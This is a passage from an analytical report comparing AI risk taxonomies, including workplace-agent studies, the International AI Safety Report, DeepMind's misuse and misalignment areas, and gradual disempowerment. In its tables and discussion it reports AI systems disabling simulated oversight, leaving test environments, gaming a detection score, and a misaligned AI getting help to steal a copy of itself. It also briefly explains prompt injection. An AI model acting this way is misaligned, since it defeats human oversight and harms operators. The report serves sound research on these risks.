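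Chinese researchers and officials are aware of the difficulty. 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) argue in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* that language-model risks arise jointly from the model's internal complexity and its interactions with the outside world. They keep the division between inherent and application risks, but add a standard "risk label card" for breaking down real incidents. 央广网 reported that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, said both rules and technical tools need strengthening for complex risks where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection.

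### Sorting by effect instead

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the opposite approach. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its report, published in November, groups the risks of the most capable AI systems into five areas by their effects:

| Area | Example | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Cloned voices of senior US officials, used to gain access to accounts | Substantial and rising rapidly |
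| Information integrity | A fake video of an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing | Substantial and spreading |
| Critical systems | Financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers | Increasing |
| Social cognition and structure | Students who did worse in exams after losing an AI tutor | Limited but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Models that left test environments and affected real systems | Emerging |

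The cloned voices and the fake video rely on similar technology, but the voices threaten people's accounts and the video threatens an election. Separating these risks is useful because a bank or an employer can respond to voice cloning, while fake election video is the responsibility of platforms and electoral authorities.

The World Internet Conference also cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those job losses in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank couldn't separate AI's contribution from other changes in hiring, so nobody can yet say which component, if any, was responsible. In a taxonomy of effects, the case can still go under social and structural risks before the cause is known.

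Effects are also easier to rank than components. The report compares risk situations by urgency and potential consequences. Fraud that spreads quickly but does limited damage each time calls for a rapid response, whereas slow changes in employment call for long-term monitoring. Where harm could be both fast and irreversible, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release. Two risks in the same area can need different responses, so the area alone doesn't determine the priority.

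The five areas also overlap. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that one incident often involves several of them and sorts incidents by their main effect, but it doesn't always follow that rule. Its report places the models that left their test environments under catastrophic risks because of what similar behaviour might lead to in future, although they affected ordinary computer systems. Misuse, as in the MIT domains, is defined partly by cause rather than by effect.

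The hallucinating surgical robot would most naturally go under critical systems. That area also covers operational failures, malicious attacks, badly set permissions and excessive reliance on AI, so the hospital would learn little from the label about what to repair. The report bases its view of who should be responsible for what on each party's actual control over components (models, interfaces, permissions and applications).

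## AI agents at work: what ten existing taxonomies miss

A hospital can test a diagnostic model thoroughly and still not know whether its patients are safe, because their safety also depends on how doctors use the model's answers. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, therefore evaluate AI at three layers. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers the people who use it or see its output, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment.

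Three years later, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used these layers to look for risks from AI agents at work. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks and uses tools, such as databases and email, with little human involvement.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example to explain the layers. A capability test can measure how often a system makes false statements. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, in what situation, and whether the product labels AI-generated content, so researchers have to study people who use the product. Whether many such errors damage trust in the news depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers, which a study of individual users can't cover.

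The argument comes from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to assess a process by examining each part separately and combining the results. This method works poorly when software and people can interact in many different ways, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

The layers are places to look for a risk, and the same risk can appear in all three. In China's framework, by contrast, each risk is supposed to have one origin. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence.

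*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases that need more than one layer to explain. It classifies 499 reported incidents by what failed, allowing several failures per incident. When lawyers or others presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, the model had invented something and a person had failed to check it. Neither failure alone would have caused the harm. Across all the incidents, problems with how people used AI came up 301 times, and problems with its development and evaluation came up 118 times. Malicious use was by far the largest group, with 198 cases, and testing the model for mistakes wouldn't reveal those.

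A test of a model can even miss how a product built on that model behaves. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias tests to GPT-5.3 Instant. They used both the ChatGPT website, as most of the public does, and the direct connection for programmers, as most evaluators do. With web search off, the website was 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the direct connection on both tests. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by as much as 8 points, and ChatGPT often answered a question in one setting that it refused in another.

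Effects on people are even harder to predict from a capability score. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) warns that models with similar scores can differ in how they behave and how they affect people.

Evaluators have nevertheless concentrated on capability. When Google DeepMind (2023) surveyed the safety evaluations then available for generative AI, 85.6% targeted capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. That count is three years old. More recently, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. They found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and that, for bias and environmental impact, it was declining. They looked only at matters that developers can often assess before anyone uses the model, which should be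 easier to evaluate than effects that appear only in use.

### From models to agents with jobs

La Malfa and colleagues kept the three layers and added the parts of a workplace agent to them. They split the capability layer into the agents, their goals and their environment, which includes the databases and other software the agents rely on. Each part can cause trouble, and so can a combination of parts that each seem to work on their own. At the human interaction layer, they ask how workers deal with agents, one another, their surroundings, the system's goals and the system as a whole.

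| Layer | Example of a risk |
|---|---|
| Capability | A quality-control agent marks every item as defective to raise its detection score, and production stops |
| Human interaction | Clinical staff feel pressure to follow an automated triage score against their own judgment |
| Systemic impact | Trading agents amplify one another's false signals and disrupt a market |

The bank chatbot's old fee table was hard to place in China's framework, but it fits clearly here because La Malfa and colleagues list outdated information among the risks from the environment. Their framework can also classify risks from several agents working together, such as two agents taking conflicting actions because nobody gave them rules for coordinating.

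### 8,356 imagined failures

Incident databases tend to miss slow harms, such as a worker gradually forgetting how to do a job without AI, because there is no single incident to report. La Malfa and colleagues therefore used a language model to generate examples of what might go wrong.

The study started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in hundreds of occupations, and used 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 job roles in 20 industries. One task for an acute care nurse is diagnosing conditions that could make a patient deteriorate rapidly. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was given a description of each task and of the three layers, and produced 8,356 risk scenarios, about four per task.

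The model also rated each scenario's severity on a four-level scale from minimal to critical, and labeled the employer's use of the agent as either augmentation, where the agent helps a worker, or automation, where it does the task alone.

Forty-five workers then rated scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. This is good evidence that the model wasn't writing nonsense, but the check was small. Each worker rated the ten scenarios chosen for their role, and there were ten roles, so the 450 ratings cover 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total. A second language model rated all the scenarios and gave a higher average for plausibility, 4.81. A plausible scenario can still be very unlikely, and La Malfa and colleagues say that their percentages describe the collection of scenarios and don't estimate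 how often anything happens at work.

To turn the scenarios into a taxonomy, they added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers attacked live agents, for a total of 8,589 cases. They matched as many cases as they could to the taxonomy by Li and colleagues, then looked for themes among the rest and made those themes into new categories. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories in four groups: agent execution, human, organizational and societal risks.

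One of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, contains none of the 8,356 scenarios that GPT-4o mini generated. It exists only because of the real incidents, so adding them was worthwhile. There may be other kinds of risk that appear in neither the generated scenarios nor any database.

### Wrong advice and fading skills

Just over half of the scenarios fall into two categories. Erroneous actions (30.6%) covers agents that misread a situation, give bad advice or carry out a task wrongly. Capability erosion (21.3%) covers workers who lose skills or stop checking what the agent does. The table shows the layers at which scenarios arise in the five largest categories and in strategic failures, a smaller category that matters for the comparison with other taxonomies.

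| Category | Share of all scenarios | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 45% | 51% | 4% |
| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Defective outputs | 8.0% | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| Reputational risks | 6.2% | 8% | 23% | 70% |
| Strategic failures | 3.5% | 89% | 3% | 8% |

With all the categories weighted by size, about 37% of the scenarios are at the capability layer, 47% at human interaction and 16% at systemic impact. In 2023, only 9.1% of evaluations targeted human interaction. But the prompt told the model to consider every layer, so the scenarios were bound to be more evenly spread than the evaluations, and a different prompt could have given different shares. The gap is therefore limited evidence that people have been testing the wrong things.

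The erroneous actions are mostly mistakes of interpretation (1,158 scenarios) and bad recommendations (946). Outright fabrication, which is classed under defective outputs, accounts for only 57. In 69.5% of the erroneous actions, the agent is helping a worker who could in principle catch the mistake. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that more accurate models alone won't solve the problem. That seems right, though better accuracy could still solve a good part of it, since 45% of these scenarios arise at the capability layer.

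They also say erroneous actions have the highest concentration of severe risks, which their own figures don't support. The category has the most scenarios rated high or critical because it is the largest category. The share of its scenarios with those ratings is 88%, compared with 91% for physical risks and 93% for employment displacement.

Capability erosion is almost entirely a risk of augmentation (97%), which many people regard as the safer way to use AI because a person stays involved. In 1,420 of the 1,782 scenarios, the worker's judgment and oversight weaken. An accountant who approves an agent's figures every day for a year may become worse at noticing a wrong one, which would make the human check a formality. The model rated 79% of these scenarios as limited in severity and almost none as critical. Rating each scenario separately probably understates the danger, because once a worker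 stops checking, every later agent error is more harmful.

Outside the generated scenarios, the evidence for this kind of decline is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an observational study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, and researchers dispute the result. Studies of pilots fit the pattern better. Automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has gone wrong, which someone supervising an agent needs to do.

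Automation tends to harm the organisation, accounting for 91% of the financial losses and 84% of the operational failures. When a worker stays involved, the harm tends to fall on the worker instead. La Malfa and colleagues recommend that employers who automate a task keep audit trails and have a way to stop the agent. Employers who keep a worker involved should test that worker's skills regularly and protect the worker's right to overrule the agent. The paper acknowledges that many workplaces fall between the two, with agents that people supervise only some of the time.

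### Ten taxonomies and the risks to a business

La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories with ten earlier taxonomies, including the MIT AI Risk Repository, CSET's harm framework, a guide from Microsoft and a taxonomy of harms from speech generators. They followed the method of *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) and took seven of the ten taxonomies from it. For each of their categories, they recorded a full match if an earlier taxonomy had a category that directly represented it, a partial match if one covered part of it, and no match otherwise.

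| Category | Full matches among the ten | Share of generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 | 4.2% |
| Physical risks | 7 | 5.6% |
| Societal functioning risks | 7 | 0.4% |
| Psychological and social risks | 6 | 4.1% |
| Erroneous actions | 2 | 30.6% |
| Manipulative behaviour by agents | 2 | 0.1% |
| Operational failures | 0 | 8.9% |
| Strategic failures | 0 | 3.5% |

Operational and strategic failures are the only categories that none of the ten taxonomies fully covers. Eight omit operational failures entirely, and seven omit strategic ones. This could matter a great deal to an employer, because operational failures include more scenarios rated critical than any other category, about 156, or twice as many as erroneous actions.

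The purposes of the earlier taxonomies help explain this gap. Many are meant to protect people from AI, so they focus on discrimination, injury and distress rather than harm to companies, such as a booking system going down for a day. A taxonomy of speech generators wouldn't be expected to cover bad corporate strategy either. An employer could therefore use one of these taxonomies as intended and still overlook the risks to its own operations.

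Erroneous actions are a more serious omission. According to La Malfa and colleagues, most of the ten taxonomies cover them only as general inaccuracy, if at all. An agent that misreads a patient's chart and one that reads it correctly but orders the wrong drug would both be "inaccurate", though the hospital would need to fix different things. Eight of the ten have a similar gap for manipulation, because they either treat deception as something people do with AI or leave it out.

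La Malfa and colleagues judged for themselves whether the older taxonomies cover their 15 top-level categories, but they didn't check whether their own taxonomy covers the older ones. Their comparison therefore can't show what the 15 categories leave out. Privacy, for example, has its own domain in the MIT repository but isn't one of the 15. Any new taxonomy would look fairly complete by this method, since its authors choose which categories to look for.

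They also tested whether their categories are distinct by measuring how similar the definitions are. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning. The low scores show that the definitions don't repeat one another, but a single event can still fit two of them. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays a supplier ten times too much, the event is both an erroneous action and a financial loss. Someone using Stock's old test, which is to look for something that belongs to two classes, would have found this overlap quickly. The taxonomy mixes dividing principles, because the agent execution group mostly describes what went wrong and the other three groups describe who or what suffers.

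### Twenty-six workers and one crowded domain

To test whether people could use the taxonomy, La Malfa and colleagues recruited 26 workers from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker classified five scenarios drawn at random from generated risks and real incidents that had not been used to build the taxonomy. They classified each scenario once with each of three taxonomies: the new one, the one by Li and colleagues, and the MIT domains. This produced 130 classifications for each taxonomy. The taxonomies appeared in random order under neutral names, and workers could answer that no category fit well.

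With the MIT domains, 52% of all classifications went to "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which served as a catch-all category. A family doctor who took part said that in a case of wrongly prescribed medication, the MIT taxonomy emphasised the technical failure, while the new one captured the danger to the patient. If a hospital counted its incidents by MIT domain, it could count the wrong prescription together with an agent's deletion of next week's appointments, and staff couldn't tell from the total whether they needed the pharmacist or the IT department.

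The scenarios were all about agents at work, and many involved an agent making a mistake, so a taxonomy with one domain for AI failures will put many of them there. The workers did not necessarily choose wrongly, and the MIT domains may still suit other purposes. But they are less useful to an employer, whose cases would look much like these. The 24 MIT subdomains might separate some of them.

Because of this crowding, La Malfa and colleagues said the MIT taxonomy only looked easy to use, and they left it out of the head-to-head comparison. Their objection is fair, since a taxonomy with a single category would be the easiest of all to use, but it also applies to judging their own taxonomy by ease of use.

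In the remaining comparison, workers rated the new taxonomy 5.75 out of 7 for ease and the one by Li and colleagues 5.46. The effect size (Cohen's d), which is the average difference divided by how widely the differences vary, was 0.20, and researchers usually call that small. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the test treated the 130 pairs of ratings as independent when they came from only 26 people. Someone who finds one taxonomy easier will probably rate it higher in all five of their pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the same p-value from 130 independent pairs would be.

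The new taxonomy won 54 of the 130 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 46. La Malfa and colleagues report a 64% preference, which leaves out the ties. With ties included, workers preferred the new taxonomy 42% of the time. Its "classification success rate" was 97.7%, against 96.2% and 96.9% for the others, a difference of one or two scenarios out of 130.

Success here seems to mean that the worker found a category that fitted. Whether the choice was right is hard to establish because these scenarios have no official answers. It would be more useful to check whether two people who classify the same scenario separately choose the same category.

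### How much agreement is luck

Two people can agree by chance, and they will do so more often if both put most things in the same category. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left once chance agreement is removed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to calculate chance agreement: multiply the shares of cases that the two coders put in each category, then add up the results. If each coder puts half of all cases in a category, they will both choose it for a quarter of the cases by chance.

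Suppose two coders sort the same risks into seven categories and agree on 70% of them. In one version, both spread the risks evenly across the categories. In the other, both put 52% of the risks in one category and 8% in each of the other six.

| | Even use | 52% in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 7 × (1/7)² ≈ 0.14 | 0.52² + 6 × 0.08² ≈ 0.31 |
| Kappa | (0.70 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.65 | (0.70 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.57 |

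The coders agree equally often in both versions, but more of their agreement in the second could be due to chance. A catch-all category can therefore make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is to anyone who reads only the percentage of agreement.

The effect is extreme when one answer is very common. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. For the label "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 97% of the records, yet kappa was only 0.17. Nearly all of that agreement was that the label didn't apply. At least one of them used it on ten records, but both used it on only one. For "content safety controls", they agreed on only 90% of the records, but kappa was much higher, at 0.70.

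The same problem affects one of the checks by La Malfa and colleagues. They had another language model re-rate 370 of the scenarios, and the two models' plausibility ratings fell into the same band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time. But the first model's average rating was 4.81 out of 5, so if positive means a score of 4 or 5, at least nine in ten of its ratings were positive. Two models that rate almost every scenario positively will almost always agree, even if neither assesses the scenarios carefully.

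According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, kappa values from different studies aren't reliably comparable, because kappa depends on the number of categories and on how common each one is. If the seven MIT domains and the 15 workplace categories both had a kappa of 0.6, that wouldn't mean the two taxonomies work equally well.

The standard version of kappa also assumes that each case belongs to only one category. If one coder files the overpaid invoice under erroneous actions and another files it under financial losses, this counts as a disagreement, although both are right. Kappa rises even when two coders agree because they made the same mistake. For example, both might read "the agent recommended the wrong dose" and choose reputational risk because the hospital might end up in the news, so neither records the danger to the patient.

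## The International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many different tasks, into only three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. An agent that recommends the wrong dose belongs under malfunctions. The series began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advises on the report. It makes no policy recommendations.

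The three groups go back to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues divide them into eight sections:

| Group | Section | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Listeners in one study took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI systems shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, and other people shifted them by 9 |
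| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a competition |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons |
| Malfunctions | Reliability | Models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions in one study |
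| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Models told to pursue a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets | Young workers lost jobs in some occupations exposed to AI, with no effect on overall employment |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking |

### Two questions in one list

Intent defines malicious use, since someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and failure defines malfunctions. Scale defines systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) The list therefore combines a question about what went wrong with a question about how widely people use AI. Asking both questions separately gives six cases:

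| What went wrong | One case | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant harm | A scammer clones a daughter's voice | People stop trusting phone calls |
| The AI failed | A chatbot misleads one doctor | The same bad advice reaches a thousand hospitals |
| Neither | A newspaper replaces one junior writer | Writing stops being a way to start a career |

Distrust of phone calls is both a malicious-use risk and a systemic one, and bad advice in a thousand hospitals is both a malfunction and a systemic risk. The loss of one junior writer's job fits none of the three groups, because nobody misused the software, it did what the newspaper wanted, and one lost job isn't a result of widespread deployment.

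Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and several of the eight sections overlap. They put manipulation under malicious use, but that section also covers AI companions that foster dependence without anyone intending it. They class loss of control as a malfunction, although they say someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page obeys them. The attack works by making a system malfunction, and they discuss it in both groups.

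The bank chatbot's wrong fee would be a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues list outdated information as an example of hallucination, and one of their remedies is retrieval-augmented generation. The bank's chatbot already used this method, but the error came from the documents it searched. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system-safety response to the report's previous edition, objects that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. The bank's customer lost €20 even though the model reliably reported what it found.

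### What the 2026 edition left out

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had three sections on malfunctions and six on systemic risks. The 2026 edition has two on each. Labour markets are the only systemic risk to keep a section, and the section on human autonomy is new.

| Topic in 2025 | Group in 2025 | What became of it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Malfunctions | Left out, though biased medical information is an example of hallucination |
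| Privacy | Systemic risks | Left out, though an agent that leaks a private photo is an example of unreliability |
| Copyright | Systemic risks | Left out |
| Environmental harm | Systemic risks | Left out, though energy use appears as a possible limit on AI progress |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic risks | No section, though agents built on the same model may fail together |
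| Global divide in AI research | Systemic risks | No section, though uneven adoption appears under labour markets |

Bengio and colleagues name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out. They don't name market concentration, and an Indian minister writes in a foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power". A reader could easily miss that market concentration no longer has its own section.

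The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It argues that a careful review of the evidence is most useful there because so much is uncertain, and that the narrower scope complements other work on AI's broader effects, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the newness of a risk is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Unfair discrimination is the most widely covered subdomain in the MIT repository, yet the eight sections would not prompt an organisation that used them as a checklist to look for it. The line between emerging and established risks is also hard to draw. The 2026 edition includes a forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which is as uncertain as many forecasts about jobs. But the forecast appears in a discussion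 of whether power shortages could slow AI down, and the effect on the climate is outside the report's scope.

The edition's evidence ends before December 2025, so its statements about what AI can do are out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could complete software tasks up to about 2.5 hours long with a 50% success rate, and that this task length was doubling roughly every seven months. They judged that AI could not yet operate on its own for long enough to cause a loss of control. At that pace, the task length would more than triple in a year, so their judgment applies to weaker systems than the ones people use now.

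### Four areas grouped by remedy

Google DeepMind's approach starts from what a developer can do about a risk. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and they plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

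| Area | What happens | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | Train it under better oversight, and restrict and monitor it like an untrusted insider |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | Test it, release it in stages and keep it away from extreme stakes |
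| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Create new norms and institutions |

A hacker might use an AI system to shut down a power grid, or an AI system might shut one down on its own initiative. A taxonomy of harms would group these two blackouts together. Shah and colleagues separate them because vetting users might stop the hacker but not an AI system that acts by itself. In a third blackout, an AI system running the grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. That would count as a mistake, which ordinary safety engineering could prevent.

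Shah and colleagues thus split what the *International AI Safety Report* calls malfunctions between misalignment and mistakes, depending on what the AI "knows". They use that word very broadly, so that an AI system knows a reason for its output if the reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. When a model rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity, the reason is inside the model, so they count this as misalignment. A chatbot that makes a joke about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was. The bank's chatbot also made a mistake if nothing in its documents showed that the fee had changed.

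Shah and colleagues say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs, but that assessing the other three areas requires examining how and where people use the model.

They also say their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. A misaligned AI system might persuade a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases they would combine the remedies for both. This works well for a developer, who loses little by applying two sets of safeguards, but it wouldn't help a regulator who has to decide which of two companies broke a rule.

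Reducing one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that does what people want is safer with most users but more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. They think that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. Until it exists, a developer who handles each area separately could make this trade-off without noticing.

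### Why DeepMind set structural risks aside

Shah and colleagues work on misuse and misalignment and leave out mistakes and structural risks. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, partly because safety engineering already prevents most disasters of that kind. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, the solution often involves norms or institutions that a developer can't create, and people may have to decide politically what counts as a solution.

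Those are good reasons for a technical paper to leave the subject to others, but they also show that structural risk is a catch-all category. The paper's examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, growing inequality, dictatorships that AI makes more stable, the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious, and a gradual loss of human control. The main thing these share is that a developer can't fix them alone. A government could deal with several of them using ordinary tools such as taxes, but it would need to separate them first.

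### Looking beyond the last step

The idea of structural risk comes largely from a criticism of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, as most discussions did in 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies then also address that step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, for example, or punishment for the culprit.

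Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the incentives to take risks would have remained.

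The influence can also run from technology to incentives. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a country could fear losing that ability and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system failed and no weapon used AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

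They offer structure as an additional perspective on any harm, including harms that look like accidents. Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, made it a separate area, limited to harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The Uber crash, the best-known example of a structural cause, would probably not count as a structural risk, because leaving the brake enabled would have prevented it. A company that follows the four areas could therefore record the crash as a mistake and never examine the incentives behind it.

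### Losing influence without a failure or an attack

Gradual disempowerment is a harder case for these taxonomies because it has no obvious last step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument has four steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work and thought. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumers' spending equals about 70% of it.
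2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles. Firms and governments that insist on keeping humans in charge fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little to lose by ignoring its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do today.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to reverse the change.

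This could be hard to notice, because people might stay rich for a long time while it happened. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the most open to doubt. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. However, Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither. There is little evidence so far of the second step at the scale the argument requires. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted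 progress in AI. The scenario is best treated as a plausible mechanism of unknown likelihood.

A taxonomy should still have a place for this risk, but the division into accidents and misuse has none. The risk meets the strict test for structural risk, because if one company refused to replace its managers with AI, its competitors could take its customers. Shah and colleagues therefore list it under structural risks, a category their paper leaves out.

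Gradual disempowerment also fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of a systemic risk, but the 2026 edition barely covers it. The section on loss of control deals only with the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote mentions a "passive" kind, in which people lose control by relying on AI too much, and refers readers to the section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios. The edition's writing group almost certainly knew of the idea, since it included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped develop it. But the passive kind has no section of its own because the report splits loss of control between malfunctions and systemic risks.

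### Can anyone regulate or test a risk with no culprit?

One could reply that a risk category has little practical use if no one is responsible for the risk. An auditor needs something that can pass or fail a test, but no test of a model would reveal gradual disempowerment, since each model might behave perfectly. A regulator would have to specify who must stop doing what, and every company could truthfully say that its own contribution was tiny.

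The reply is right about tests of individual products but less convincing about measurement in general, because governments routinely measure things that no single company causes, such as unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material people still create themselves. They also suggest the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether citizens can follow their own laws, but this measure seems weak, since legislation can become complicated without AI. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what levels of these measures should cause alarm, and Kulveit and colleagues list how to find such thresholds as an open question.

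Analysts also have methods for studying risks that arise between organisations, and can start using them without knowing who is responsible for the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it one category. Two of these are whether the harm comes from one agent or several, and whether its causes form a simple chain or include feedback loops. When there are several agents, Chin recommends mapping how they interact. When there are feedback loops, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique which analysts use to find dangerous interactions as well as broken parts.

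Regulation doesn't require a single party to be at fault either. No one manufacturer was responsible for damage to the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals that caused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite that treaty as evidence that countries can cooperate against the unintended effects of a technology. A rule that binds every competitor also removes much of the pressure to replace humans, because a company that keeps them in charge no longer loses customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI and limiting what AI systems may own. These rules would apply to identifiable companies, even though none of them caused the problem alone.

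Enforcement would be much harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule could become the richest. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This is a strong reason to doubt that regulation would succeed, but the category is still useful, because without it governments would be less likely to collect the figures that could show whether the process had begun.

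The lack of a responsible party is more troubling when a company uses it as an excuse. Uber could have called its crash structural and blamed competition in the car industry, even though its own engineers turned off the brake under pressure from its managers. An investigator can avoid this by recording both the structural cause and the decisions of particular people. Competition then helps explain why the engineers took the risk, but it doesn't excuse the company for letting them.

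## The EU AI Act: separate rules for models and systems

The European Union's AI Act uses two classifications to decide which legal duties a company has. It classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and general-purpose AI models by how capable they are and how far their effects could spread. If a software company builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the tool falls under the rules for systems and the language model under the rules for models, so each company is responsible for its own part.

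### Sorting systems by use

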